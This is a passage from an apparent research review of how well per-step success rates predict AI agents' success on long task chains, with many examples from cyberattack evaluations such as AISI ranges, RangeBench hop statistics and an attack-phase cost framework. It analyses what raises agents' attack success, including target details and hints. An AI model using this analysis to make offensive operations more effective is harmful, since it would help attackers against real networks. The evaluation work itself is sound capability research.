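Wan and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is selective grading. The agent receives a single goal for the whole chain, and the software grades only the last subtask and the earlier results that the chain depends on. The chains are designed to have few of these dependencies. The median successful run of a 20-subtask chain made 14 calls, so many successful runs probably did not carry out every subtask separately. A subtask that a model often fails lowers the product, even if the model can finish the chain without it.

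The other explanation is that success at different subtasks is correlated within a run. A model that succeeds in the early part of a world tends to succeed in the later part too. Failures then cluster in a few runs, so more runs have none.

The experiment does not separate these explanations, but the consistency of the models' results offers some evidence. Correlation between steps can matter only if a model's results vary from run to run, and the strongest models' results hardly varied. Across all the tasks, their average success rate was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than the share of tasks they passed in all five attempts. If a model always fails a certain subtask when tested on it alone, the product for any chain containing that subtask is zero, and correlation cannot explain a success on that chain. If the model completes the chain anyway, either the chain does not require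 the subtask or the subtask is easier within the chain. Selective grading therefore probably explains much of the gap for the strongest models. Correlation could explain more of the gap for a model like GPT-5.4 mini, whose average success rate was 26.3 points above its share of tasks passed every time.

Wan and colleagues published records of all 44,362 runs, so someone could count how many subtasks the successful runs completed and directly measure how much of the gap comes from skipped steps.

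The failed runs were also less spread out than one would expect if every added subtask brought a new risk. In the nine remaining worlds, 219 of 855 runs of 20-subtask chains failed. In 169 of those failures, the agent put the system in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer or declared none. If the runs had been graded only on the system's state, 94% of all 855 would have passed.

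Two worlds account for 167 of those 169 failures. Their success rates were 4.2% and 17.9%, so the rate in the other seven was about 92%, almost the same as for single subtasks. Length alone did little to lower success in those seven. Two final answers caused most of the drop, and with only nine worlds, a different selection could have changed the average a lot.

### What correlated failures do to a chain

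*Beyond pass@1* makes the opposite claim about correlation. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that when failures at different steps are positively correlated, the chance of passing every step falls far below the product. For two steps, simple algebra shows otherwise:

P(pass both) = P(pass step 1) × P(pass step 2) + covariance.

The covariance measures how much more often both steps succeed than they would if their successes were independent. Failures have the same covariance as successes, so if the steps tend to fail together, they also tend to succeed together. If each step's success rate is fixed, positive correlation raises the chance of passing both.

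Suppose each step fails in ten of 100 runs.

| Result | Runs, if failures are independent | Runs, if failures tend to coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both steps | 81 | 86 |
| Fail only step 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Fail only step 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Fail both steps | 1 | 6 |

In the last column, the 20 failures occur in 14 runs instead of 19, so five more runs have no failures. The covariance is 0.05, the difference between 86% and 81%. For this case, the formula in *Beyond pass@1* gives an upper limit of 78%, which is below the true figure of 86%.

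Khanal and colleagues correctly calculate that positive correlation makes the number of failures per run more variable, but they wrongly infer from this that fewer runs will have no failures. If the average number of failures stays the same, greater variability can mean that a few runs have many failures while more runs have none, as in the example.

With three or more steps, the chance of passing them all can be slightly below the product of their separate success rates, even if every pair of steps is positively correlated. This can happen with three steps if failures rarely coincide but always affect all three when they do. It can't happen if the steps are independent apart from a shared cause that makes some runs better at every step.

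Correlated steps can still have lower success rates. A mistake at one step may make later steps harder, which lowers the share of all runs that pass them. But once a run fails a required step in an ordered chain, it has failed the chain, so its later failures don't change end-to-end success. A mistake therefore affects the later factors in the product rule only if the agent still passes the step where it made the mistake.

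Khanal and colleagues also present results from 23,392 runs in which ten open models attempted 396 tasks of different lengths. They treat a long task as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of its attempts at short tasks. Raising that rate to the fourth power predicts a 33.0% pass rate on long tasks, but the actual rate was only 22.2%. The paper takes gaps like this as a sign of correlated errors. But eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, had a predicted pass rate of 29.5% and an actual rate of 62.6%.

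Neither kind of gap is strong evidence about correlation, because the long tasks were not built from the short ones and may have contained harder or easier steps. The paper also reports that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended without a single completed subtask rose from 1% for the shortest tasks to 25% for the longest. Again, that could mean that early mistakes persist, or that the longest tasks had harder first subtasks.

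### A constant chance of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how AI agents' success declines with the length of a task. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a human would need. If *h* is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, then

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

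An agent with an *h* of one hour would complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord found that the model fitted results published by METR, a research non-profit that compares AI agents with human experts on software and research tasks.

If the hazard is constant, multiplying the steps' success rates gives the chain's success rate exactly. For an hour's work split into six ten-minute steps, the product is the same as the formula's answer for the full hour. An evaluator wouldn't even need to test the steps, because the length of the chain would be enough to predict its success. This is a strong prediction, and the results in *Beyond pass@1* allow a later check of it on a different set of tasks.

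The short tasks there take a person at most five minutes, the long ones at least 30, and the very long ones at least 120, so a long task takes at least six times as long as a short one, and a very long one at least 24 times as long. If a model had the same constant hazard on all tasks, its success rate on long tasks could be at most the sixth power of its rate on short ones. The table compares this ceiling, and the corresponding one for very long tasks, with the results of four models.

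| Model | Short tasks | Ceiling for long tasks | Result on long tasks | Ceiling for very long tasks | Result on very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 64% | 84.8% | 17% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 73% | 78.8% | 28% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 19% | 22.2% | 0.1% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 2% | 12.1% | below 0.1% | 8.1% |

All ten models exceeded both ceilings. Some differences on long tasks are within the margin of error, but those on very long tasks are too large to be due to chance.

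Differences between tasks could produce this pattern. If a model nearly always passes most tasks and nearly always fails the rest, whatever their length, its average success rate will hardly fall as tasks get longer. Human working time may also be a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes can require only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks of similar length require 15 to 25. The average partial-credit score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

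A constant hazard may still describe one agent on one kind of task, but it looks doubtful as a general rule, and no other rule has clearly replaced it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on them.

### How one mistake leads to another

A constant hazard also requires that an agent's past has no effect on its next action. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that the two are strongly related. They studied 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use and science. For the first two domains, they had labels marking every action as correct or incorrect, based on what the agent knew at the time. The labels apply to single actions, about 30 per run on average, so a checkpoint in an attack chain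 would usually cover several actions.

| Domain | Next action wrong after a correct one | Next action wrong after a wrong one | Task solved despite a first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 72% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 19% |

The recovery figures in the last column show how much the environment matters. In software engineering, failing tests and error messages reveal many mistakes, so agents often fixed them even when their own reasoning had missed them. In computer use, agents usually noticed a problem but had less feedback to help them fix it. Rahman and colleagues treat the recovery figures as provisional because they come from smaller samples.

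Such clustering can make flawless runs more common. Suppose that in a 28-action run, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the previous action was wrong, with the software-engineering rates in the table. About 4.8% of actions would then be wrong, and 42% of runs would contain no mistakes. If mistakes were independent and occurred at the same 4.8% rate, only 25% of runs would contain none. The difference is again due to positive covariance, this time over a longer series of steps.

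The table does not prove that mistakes cause further mistakes. It combines many models and tasks, and a weak model on a hard task would make frequent mistakes even if no mistake affected the next. Rahman and colleagues had language models judge which mistakes were new and which resulted from earlier ones. The share judged to be new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, which suggests that at least some mistakes lead to others. However, two such judges agreed only moderately well on which mistakes were new.

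In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns on a simple task and measuring its accuracy on later turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made. Larger models still showed the effect, but models that reasoned before answering showed it much less.

### What a clean prepared state leaves out

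A prepared state built from a golden solution gives every run a correct starting point, but the agent's own work on earlier steps may contain a mistake that the checkpoint does not catch, such as a damaged file or a false belief about the network. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended with an action that looked correct, so an evaluator can't rely on visible signs of trouble.

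Hidden mistakes could make the milestone method overestimate an agent's success on the full chain. Suppose that one in five runs that pass a checkpoint contains a hidden mistake, and that the agent succeeds at the next step 97% of the time from a clean state but 60% of the time after a hidden mistake. A test from a prepared state would give 97%, but the agent's success rate on that step in the chain would be just under 90%. Over ten such steps, the product of the measured rates would be 74%, while the agent would complete the chain only about 33% of the time.

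A study of failed runs suggests that agents seldom correct such mistakes unaided. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or state. The study included only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

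Wang and colleagues also asked whether restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have helped. The annotating model labeled this as sufficient in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would probably have followed again. Starting from a golden solution can remove these faults too, because the human has already made the earlier decisions and the agent inherits a good plan that it might never have made.

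Hidden damage makes the estimate too high, because a run that passes a step with undetected damage finds the next step harder than it was in the test. But a shared cause that makes some runs good at every step makes the estimate too low, because the runs that pass the early steps are then better than average. Either could produce a cluster of failures in the record of full runs.

Højmark and colleagues started later tests from the agent's own successful runs, which preserves much of the hidden damage. Checkpoints would catch more of it if they examined the whole state, not only whether the agent achieved the immediate goal.

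### Separate security tasks and full cyber ranges

No published study appears to have made the same comparison for attack chains by multiplying the measured success rates of their steps. AISI's 2026 results come closest, because they cover both separate security tasks and full cyber ranges. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, the model's results on separate tasks were broadly comparable to those of other leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at several levels of difficulty. But Mythos Preview was the only one of these models to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range.

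By May the separate tasks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. AISI estimated that six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview passed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 passed five every time. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. That newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

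These separate tasks would have predicted success on the ranges poorly. If every step of The Last Ones were as hard as an expert-level challenge, a 73% success rate per step would mean finishing about once in 24,000 runs, but the April version of Mythos Preview finished three times in ten. Near-perfect results on the longest tasks would suggest that the models nearly always finish the ranges, which they did not. The tasks differ in difficulty from the range's steps and don't require an agent to keep an operation going across a network.

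Even tests of the actual steps would have to be very precise. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success once the agent has passed the earlier ones, the agent needs 96.3% per step to finish 30% of runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. With ten attempts at each step, an agent at either rate would get perfect scores on most steps. The full runs are imprecise too, since three successes in ten and six in ten could come from agents with the same true success rate.

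Counting a task as solved if the model ever succeeds also hides these differences. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 separate challenges at least once, which is not comparable with its average success rate of 59% on full scenarios. In APIFlow-Bench, the 19 models each solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but solved between 42.2% and 86.1% all five times. Wan and colleagues conclude that the models' ranking mainly reflects consistency. As with RepliBench, the rate of success in at least one of several attempts is the wrong measure to multiply across steps.

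### How token budgets change the comparison

The separate tasks and the ranges also had different token limits. When AISI estimated the length of tasks that models can complete, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones. It allowed 50 million for the expert-level challenges in April and up to 100 million for a full range.

A token limit that is too small makes a step look harder than it is. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always passed every long task except one, and it always passed that one without the limit. AISI says newer models benefit most from higher limits and performance on its ranges would probably continue to improve beyond 100 million tokens. An estimate of end-to-end success therefore applies only to a stated token budget.

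Generous limits in step tests can cause the opposite error, because the steps of a full run have to share one budget. A budget of 100 million tokens, divided equally, would give each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones about three million. An evaluator who allowed 50 million tokens for each step would give the agent 1.6 billion in total, 16 times the budget of the full run. Equal division would be too strict, however, because an agent can finish easy steps with few tokens and use the rest on hard ones. The limit for a step should depend on how many tokens the agent usually has left when it reaches that step, which a test from a golden solution cannot measure.

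### The Zero Energy range

In the newest results, agents complete the full chain so often that little gap remains between step success and chain success. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs still leave some uncertainty, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would solve all 12 about 5% of the time.

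AISI cautions that these results do not apply to models with safeguards switched on, as in public use. Running the full chain avoids the problem of combining separate success rates, but the results still hold only for the test conditions.

### When multiplication was accurate, too low and too high

The table lists the experiments that allow a numerical comparison. All the figures are averages over models, tasks or both, and none of the tasks is an attack.

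| Experiment | Product of success rates on the parts | Success on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| APIFlow-Bench, two subtasks | about 84% | about 84% |
| APIFlow-Bench, 20 subtasks | 41.4% | 74.4% |
| Højmark and colleagues, strict grading | 44% | 46% |
| Højmark and colleagues, final answer only | 44% | 58% |
| ChainSWE, three to five related bugs | 20.0% | 17.0% |

For ChainSWE, the share of chains fully repaired from golden states stands in for the product.

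The most convincing agreement comes from Højmark and colleagues' strict grading, where only the listed route counted and the later tests mostly started from the agent's own successful work. The two-subtask result in APIFlow-Bench is weaker evidence because errors cancelled out.

Multiplying the step success rates gave too low an estimate of chain success when an agent could complete the chain without passing every listed step. This happened when only the final answer was graded, and it probably explains much of the gap between estimated and actual success on APIFlow-Bench's longest chains. The estimate would also be too low if successes on different steps were positively correlated within a run, or if the step tests gave the agent a smaller token budget than it had in the chain.

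The product of the step success rates slightly overestimated success on the full chain in ChainSWE, where agents had to build on their own repairs instead of the human developers' fixes. The error could be much larger if checkpoints missed serious mistakes, or if each step test gave the agent a fresh budget, better access or a plan it wouldn't have made itself.

Several of these conditions can hold in the same test, and their effects can cancel out. An agent might carry hidden mistakes from step to step but also know a shortcut past one of the steps. The product of its step success rates could then be 40%, the same as its measured success rate on the full chain. If a defender later closed the shortcut, that product would overestimate the agent's chance of completing the chain.

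## When one step decides the outcome

The product of the steps' success rates can't exceed the smallest of them, because multiplying by a rate of at most 100% can't raise the result. If an agent passes one required step in 10% of attempts and always passes the others, it completes the chain 10% of the time, and any weakness elsewhere lowers that figure. A bottleneck step is one whose low success rate largely determines end-to-end success.

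### How much the other steps matter

Suppose a chain has six steps. An agent passes five of them 95% of the time and the remaining one 10% of the time.

| Change to the agent | End-to-end success |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| The five strong steps rise to 100% | 10.0% |
| The weak step rises to 20% | 15.5% |
| The weak step rises to 50% | 38.7% |
| The weak step rises to 95% | 73.5% |

Raising a step's success rate from *p* to 100% multiplies end-to-end success by 1/*p*. This is a tenfold increase for the weak step, which succeeds 10% of the time, but an increase of only about 5% for each of the others, which succeed about 95% of the time. The same limit on the gain from improving one step applies in conjunctive models.

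The ceiling holds in some cases where multiplication fails. If a shared cause makes an agent pass or fail every step together, the product of the separate rates is too low, but the smallest rate equals the chain's success rate. The ceiling still depends on the transport assumption, and it applies only if the agent can't avoid the step.

An evaluator can't tell from a low final score whether a chain has a bottleneck. Six steps with success rates of about 65% each also give 7.7%, and perfecting any one of them would raise that only to about 12%. The weak point may also lie outside the main work, as in APIFlow-Bench, where most failures on the longest chains came from the final answer. The evaluator has to examine the runs themselves to find the cause.

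### A memory test that most failed runs never reached

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated security task to test whether agents can remember information and use it later. The agent has to find a randomly generated value, take two, eight or 20 further actions depending on the version, and then use the value to get the final result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in five of 15 runs, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. From these totals, Flash appears to have a poor memory.

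The researchers also recorded ten checkpoints in each run. An agent got credit for a checkpoint only if the relevant evidence appeared in the output it received. The gating checkpoint is the earliest point at which the agent has what it needs to use the ability being tested. In this task, that is when the agent sees the value it must remember. Flash reached this checkpoint in only six runs and succeeded in five of them. In nine of its ten failures, it never saw the value, so those runs provide no evidence about its memory.

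Checkpoints show where a run stopped but not why. In the logs, Flash often kept trying to log in to one service when it could have found the value through other services. Shao and colleagues tested this as a possible explanation.

An earlier experiment had already shown that it matters where in a task the agent gets help. In each of five pairs of matching runs, one run included a reminder of the value late in the task and the other did not. Both runs got far enough for a comparison in only two pairs, and the agent succeeded in all four of those runs. Most of the failures had happened before the reminder could have any effect.

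For the main experiment, the researchers used the eight-action version and 92 seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the randomly generated details of a task, so runs with the same seed face the same task. Flash attempted each seed under three conditions:

- with a targeted message, which explained what type of connection each service used;
- with a placebo, a message of the same length that contained no useful information;
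- with no message.

Both messages arrived after the agent's second command. The targeted message did not reveal the value, its location or anything about the later stages. Shao and colleagues fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the comparison in advance.

Faults in the test software ended seven runs early, five of them with the placebo, leaving 87 seeds for the main comparison. Flash reached the gating checkpoint in 95.4% of runs with the targeted message and 65.5% with the placebo. On 32 seeds, Flash reached the checkpoint with only one of the two messages, and in 29 of these cases it was the targeted one. If the content of the message made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 390,000 experiments. The conclusion holds whether or not the five missing placebo runs count as reaching the checkpoint.

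End-to-end success rose almost as much, from 64.4% to 94.3%, because Flash rarely failed once it had seen the value. Across all three conditions, 205 of the 210 runs that reached the gating checkpoint succeeded. With the placebo, a perfect memory would have raised end-to-end success only from 64.4% to 65.5%.

The success rate after the checkpoint was also nearly the same with the targeted message (86 of 88 runs) and with no message (63 of 65). Help at the early step did not seem to make the later steps easier or harder, which is what the transport assumption requires. However, this is only one task, and Flash succeeded at the later steps so often without help that the results could hardly have shown an improvement.

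The comparison with the placebo may slightly overstate the benefit. Flash reached the checkpoint in 72.2% of runs with no message. The targeted message raised the rate by about 23 percentage points over that baseline and about 30 over the placebo. The placebo may have distracted the agent, or its lower rate may be due to chance.

### The same message given to a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same seeds, messages and limits. This time the targeted message made the results worse. The newer model reached the gating checkpoint in 98.9% of runs with the placebo but only 79.1% with the targeted message. The two conditions gave different results on 20 of the 91 usable seeds, and the placebo did better on 19 of them. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 25,000 experiments.

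| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the checkpoint, placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Reached the checkpoint, targeted message | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Succeeded after reaching it, all conditions | 97.6% | 36.1% |
| End-to-end success, placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| End-to-end success, targeted message | 94.3% | 30.8% |

The newer model nearly always found the value without help, but only 90 of the 249 runs that reached the checkpoint succeeded, so its bottleneck was somewhere in the later steps. The experiment does not show what went wrong in those steps or why the targeted message reduced the chance of finding the value. The 13-point difference in end-to-end success between the two messages could be due to chance.

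The placebo may also have had an effect. The newer model had 68 of its 90 successes in runs with messages, which leaves about 22 successes in roughly 90 runs with no message. This suggests that the model succeeded more often with an irrelevant message than with none. An evaluator who compared the targeted message only with no message might have concluded that the information in it helped.

These results show that a new model may have a different bottleneck from an older one. Suppose an evaluator had concluded from the older model that finding the value was the only hard part, and had retested only that part on the newer model. The evaluator would have multiplied the newer model's 98.9% on that part by the older model's 97.6% on the remaining steps, and predicted 96.5% success with the placebo. The newer model succeeded 44.0% of the time, less often than the older one.

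Other studies find that the main weakness differs from model to model. In *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which tested models on simulated network attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed when confirming access late in the attack, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had more trouble extracting the information it needed and recovering from repeated errors. All the models repeatedly struggled to keep control of the intended machine and to obtain and switch between accounts, and they repeatedly mistook partial results for success.

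The main weakness can also change with the length of the task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 3,100 runs in four domains and found that planning mistakes and memory problems came to dominate the failures as tasks grew longer. The bottleneck in a short version of a chain may therefore differ from the bottleneck in the full version.

### Success at one, two and three hops

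In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale data on where agents stop. They built RangeBench, a set of 1,148 simulated networks, by combining known weaknesses into 287 attack chains and placing each chain in four networks of different sizes. Every chain has three hops, meaning the agent must take over three machines in order, each giving access to the next. Software checks a hidden objective on each machine, so a single run shows how many hops the agent completed.

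Four models made one attempt at each network, with detailed information about the targets.

| Model | Completed the first hop | Completed all three hops | Share of first-hop successes that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

The shares come from full runs, so they are actual factors in the product rule. The first hop was the weakest step, although Jiang and colleagues emphasise the last column, which shows that between a quarter and almost half of the runs that got into the network failed later. Kimi-K3 completed the first hop in 73.8% of runs, then passed each of the later two about 87% of the time when it reached them. It would finish 75.5% of runs if it never failed the first hop and its later rates stayed the same, and 73.8% if it never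 failed after the first hop. The two later hops together therefore lowered its success rate about as much as the first hop did.

The first hop may look harder than it is, because refusals at the outset also count as failures there. Time limits could also make the later hops look harder. Each run was limited to one hour, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median run in the largest networks lasted about that long, so some of its failures at later hops may have been due to a lack of time rather than skill. Jiang and colleagues say evaluators would need to start runs from a standard position inside the network to separate the difficulty of the later hops from the difficulty of keeping a long attack going. Their study did not include such runs.

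The researchers also varied how much the agent knew at the start. At the lowest level, it received only the address of the entry point and the goal. The middle level added a map of the network. The highest level added the services on each target, the known weakness of each one and any login details the attack required. No level included instructions for exploiting the weaknesses.

| Model | Address and goal | Plus network map | Plus details of the targets |
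|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map helped a little, while the details of the targets roughly tripled success. So working out what to attack, and with what, seems to have been a much greater obstacle than finding a way around the network. But Jiang and colleagues provided the details together and measured only their combined effect. The login details might have let a model skip a step of the attack, and the name of a known weakness might have helped it retrieve information about that weakness from its training.

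In the published outcomes of a separate collection of 4,393 runs, Kimi-K3 completed the first hop in 46% of runs when given only the address and goal, and finished from there in 33% of those. With the map, the rates were 53% and 38%, and with the details of the targets, they were 74% and 76%. Compared with the map, the details doubled the chance of finishing after the first hop but raised the chance of completing that hop by only about 40%.

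Which step is weakest also depends on how an evaluator divides the chain. When the agent is given only the address and goal, its success rate on the first hop is 46%. If the last two hops count as one step, that step is the weakest, at 33%. If they count as separate steps and are equally hard, each has a success rate of about 57%, and the first hop is the weakest. Dividing a hard step can make the bottleneck seem to disappear without changing the agent's chance of completing the chain.

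The benchmark includes only networks that another AI agent managed to complete with instructions, so the success rates don't apply to attack chains in general. The estimates are also less precise than 1,148 networks might suggest, because the four versions of each chain are closely related. The researchers conservatively estimate that each overall success rate could be off by eight points, and a difference between two conditions by 16. The effect of the target details on Kimi-K3 is well beyond that 16-point margin, but the effect of the map is not.

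### A hint that leaves another obstacle

Removing one obstacle may leave another in place. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o simulated office tasks and added hints in stages. In one task, the agent had to choose advertising channels to reach as many people as possible within a budget. The score was the share of checkpoints it completed.

| Hint | Score |
|---|---|
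| None | 0.31 |
| Correct population data | 0.62 |
| The right method of calculation | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

When the agent was given only the correct data, it did not use a method that would find the best combination of channels. It also got the wrong answer when given only the right method, because it used its own incorrect data. With both hints, it solved the task. If only an optimal final plan had counted, each hint would have appeared useless by itself. An evaluator who removes one obstacle at a time can therefore miss both bottlenecks.

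A hint's apparent importance also depends on what help the agent already has. The correct data added 0.31 when it was the only hint, but 0.15 when the agent already had the right method.

In another task, planning a company event, the agent's score rose from 0.17 to 0.72 when it received the valid dates and the necessary files. The score stayed at 0.72 after a hint about which data to use and then a full description of the best strategy. Fu and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle was accurate calculation. That is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the agent the correct calculations. The dates and files also came in the same hint, so we can't tell which of them the agent had been missing.

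Hints can also save part of an agent's budget or draw its attention away from something else. A placebo of the same length, like the one Shao and colleagues used, controls for the interruption but not for every effect of the information. A targeted message might raise success by removing the suspected obstacle or by discouraging the agent from wasting actions elsewhere.

### Phases that cost the most

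*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google DeepMind, uses "bottleneck" to mean a phase that is expensive for an attacker, not one that often fails. Under this framework, evaluators choose representative types of attack, identify the expensive phases, and test whether AI could make them cheaper. This is meant to help defenders decide which protections to strengthen first.

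The framework divides an attack into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the tools for the attack), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Ten security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards and estimated how many days of work and how much money each phase would take if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

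By this definition, every attack has at least one bottleneck, because the most expensive of seven phases must account for at least a seventh of the total cost, or about 14%. Weaponization was the most expensive phase on average, at 36% of the cost, followed by reconnaissance at 19%. These averages come from few attacks, so a single attack can change them greatly. The final phase, actions on objectives, cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack.

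A costly phase is not necessarily a bottleneck for success, because the costs of phases add while their success rates multiply. If AI made weaponization free, an attack with these average shares would cost 36% less. If AI raised one step's success rate from 10% to 100%, the chain would succeed ten times as often. A step that takes one minute and works one time in 20 barely affects the cost of one attempt, but it limits the whole chain's success rate to at most 5%. It also raises the average cost of a successful attack, because the attacker needs more attempts.

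Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges chosen to cover the costly phases, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for developing malicious software, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. These scores are now of historical interest because, according to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models are saturating many established tests of this kind. They still suggest that an AI system's weakest area need not be the most expensive phase for people. The model did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, but the exploitation phase accounted for only about 10% of the estimated human cost. This comparison is inexact because the exploitation challenges included developing the exploits, which may belong partly to weaponization.

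*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) compares each model's token use, number of attempts and time on a subtask with those of the other models, and counts only the amounts above average. A subtask that takes every model the same amount of each scores zero, even if it is the hardest part of the attack. The score can therefore show where one model is inefficient, but not which step limits all of them.

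### When the diagnosis depends on who divides the task

In their study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Lohrasbi and colleagues also asked why the agents got stuck. In two simulated attacks, they gave the agent an expert's list of subtasks, an instruction to write its own list, or only the goal and what it could observe. Five language models then read the log of each run and voted on the main cause of difficulty.

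In the attack that started from an ordinary workstation, the judges usually found that an agent given the expert's list of steps had a workable plan but carried it out incorrectly. When the four main models wrote their own lists, the judges blamed poor planning for all four. The pattern was nearly reversed in the attack that started from an administrator's server. There, the judges mostly blamed planning or a failure to adapt when the agent had the expert's list, and execution when the models wrote their own. Supplying the list of steps may therefore hide a planning problem in one scenario but not in another.

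The evidence for each diagnosis is limited. The researchers analysed only the best run for each combination of model and condition, and at least four of the five judges agreed in only 12 of the 23 complete cases. The researchers also ran no experiment to test the diagnoses, so the judges' verdicts are still hypotheses, as was Shao and colleagues' first reading of their logs before their experiment.

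The difficulty of a stage also depends on the target. Yang and colleagues report that in PentestEval, the average score for gathering weaknesses ranged from 0.05 to 0.61 across 12 simulated targets. A stage that limits success on one target may not be much of an obstacle on another, and an average over all the targets doesn't show this.

### Steps that agents avoid

The ceiling set by the weakest step no longer applies if the agent can get around that step. In one run that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly failed to obtain login details by the method it had planned, then switched to a different method and completed the attack. If an evaluator had listed the original method as a required step and measured a success rate of zero for it, the ceiling for the whole attack would also have been zero.

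Agents can also avoid the behaviour that a test is supposed to measure. Another of Shao and colleagues' tasks gave the agent an unclear result and was meant to compare what happened when it tried the same approach again. In 20 runs, no agent got a second unclear result, because the agents generally switched approaches after the first. Most of these runs succeeded, but they provided no evidence for the intended comparison.

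If an agent completes the full chain even once without passing a supposedly required step, the ceiling doesn't apply. Evaluators can look for such runs only when the agent sometimes completes the chain. If it never has, they have to judge from the network's design whether another route exists.
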